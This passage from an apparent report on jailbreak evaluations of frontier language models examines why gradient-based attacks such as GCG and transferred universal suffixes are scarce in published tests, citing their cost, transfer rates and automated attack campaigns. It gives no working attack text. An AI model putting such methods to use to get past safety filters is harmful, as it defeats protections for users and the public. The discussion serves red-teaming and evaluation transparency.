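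Differences between the tests may explain why OpenAI's 59% looks inconsistent with FAR.AI's failure to find any universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used different attacks and targeted the complete service. OpenAI's figure probably excludes the filters, because OpenAI presents it as evidence of better training in the model itself.

### Why gradient-based attacks are scarce in these tests

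Evaluators may leave out gradient-based attacks because the attacks work badly without the target's weights, or evaluators may rarely have tried them on current models. Citing cost, Timm and colleagues excluded GCG and every other method that searches repeatedly against a target, though they expect such methods to be particularly effective on the best-defended models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore apply only to fixed templates.

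Cost is a good reason to leave out a new search for every request, but a poor reason to leave out universal suffixes developed on open models. *Sockpuppetting* put the average search for a universal suffix at about five A100-hours, or $10 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is less than the $58 spent finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, although a cheap suffix is of little use if it doesn't transfer. Once found, a suffix is fixed text that an evaluator could add to a template like any other building block.

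Evaluators also run large automated attacks that require only sending prompts and reading answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker model to run four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests in hundreds of thousands of attempts, and every apparent success was judged a second time.

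The best evidence that suffixes work badly comes from the transfer experiments, where GCG injections optimized on a small open model succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such results give evaluators reason to test other attacks instead. But the experiments used prompt injections from a single source model, and the targets are now more than a year old. The lack of published results on jailbreaking the newest models with suffixes seems to reflect a lack of testing more than failed attempts.

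Readers could interpret test results more easily if evaluators listed the attacks they tried. In a study of 15 closed models, Cisco (2026) recommends publishing success rates for each family of attack strategies with every release. Including transferred suffixes would be informative even if they never succeeded, because readers would know they had been tested.

The scarcity also affects results for open models. Artificial Analysis runs these models locally, so it could attack them with gradients, but a common set of attacks has to be usable on closed models too. An index built this way can understate what someone could do after downloading the weights.

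Laboratories can run a gradient search directly on their own models. The chapter on robustness in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection, but none for gradient-based attacks. The company's automated red-teaming might still include them. A laboratory also has less reason to publish such a test than to run it, because the result would show what an attacker who had stolen the weights could do, and most readers of a system card want to know what an ordinary user could do.
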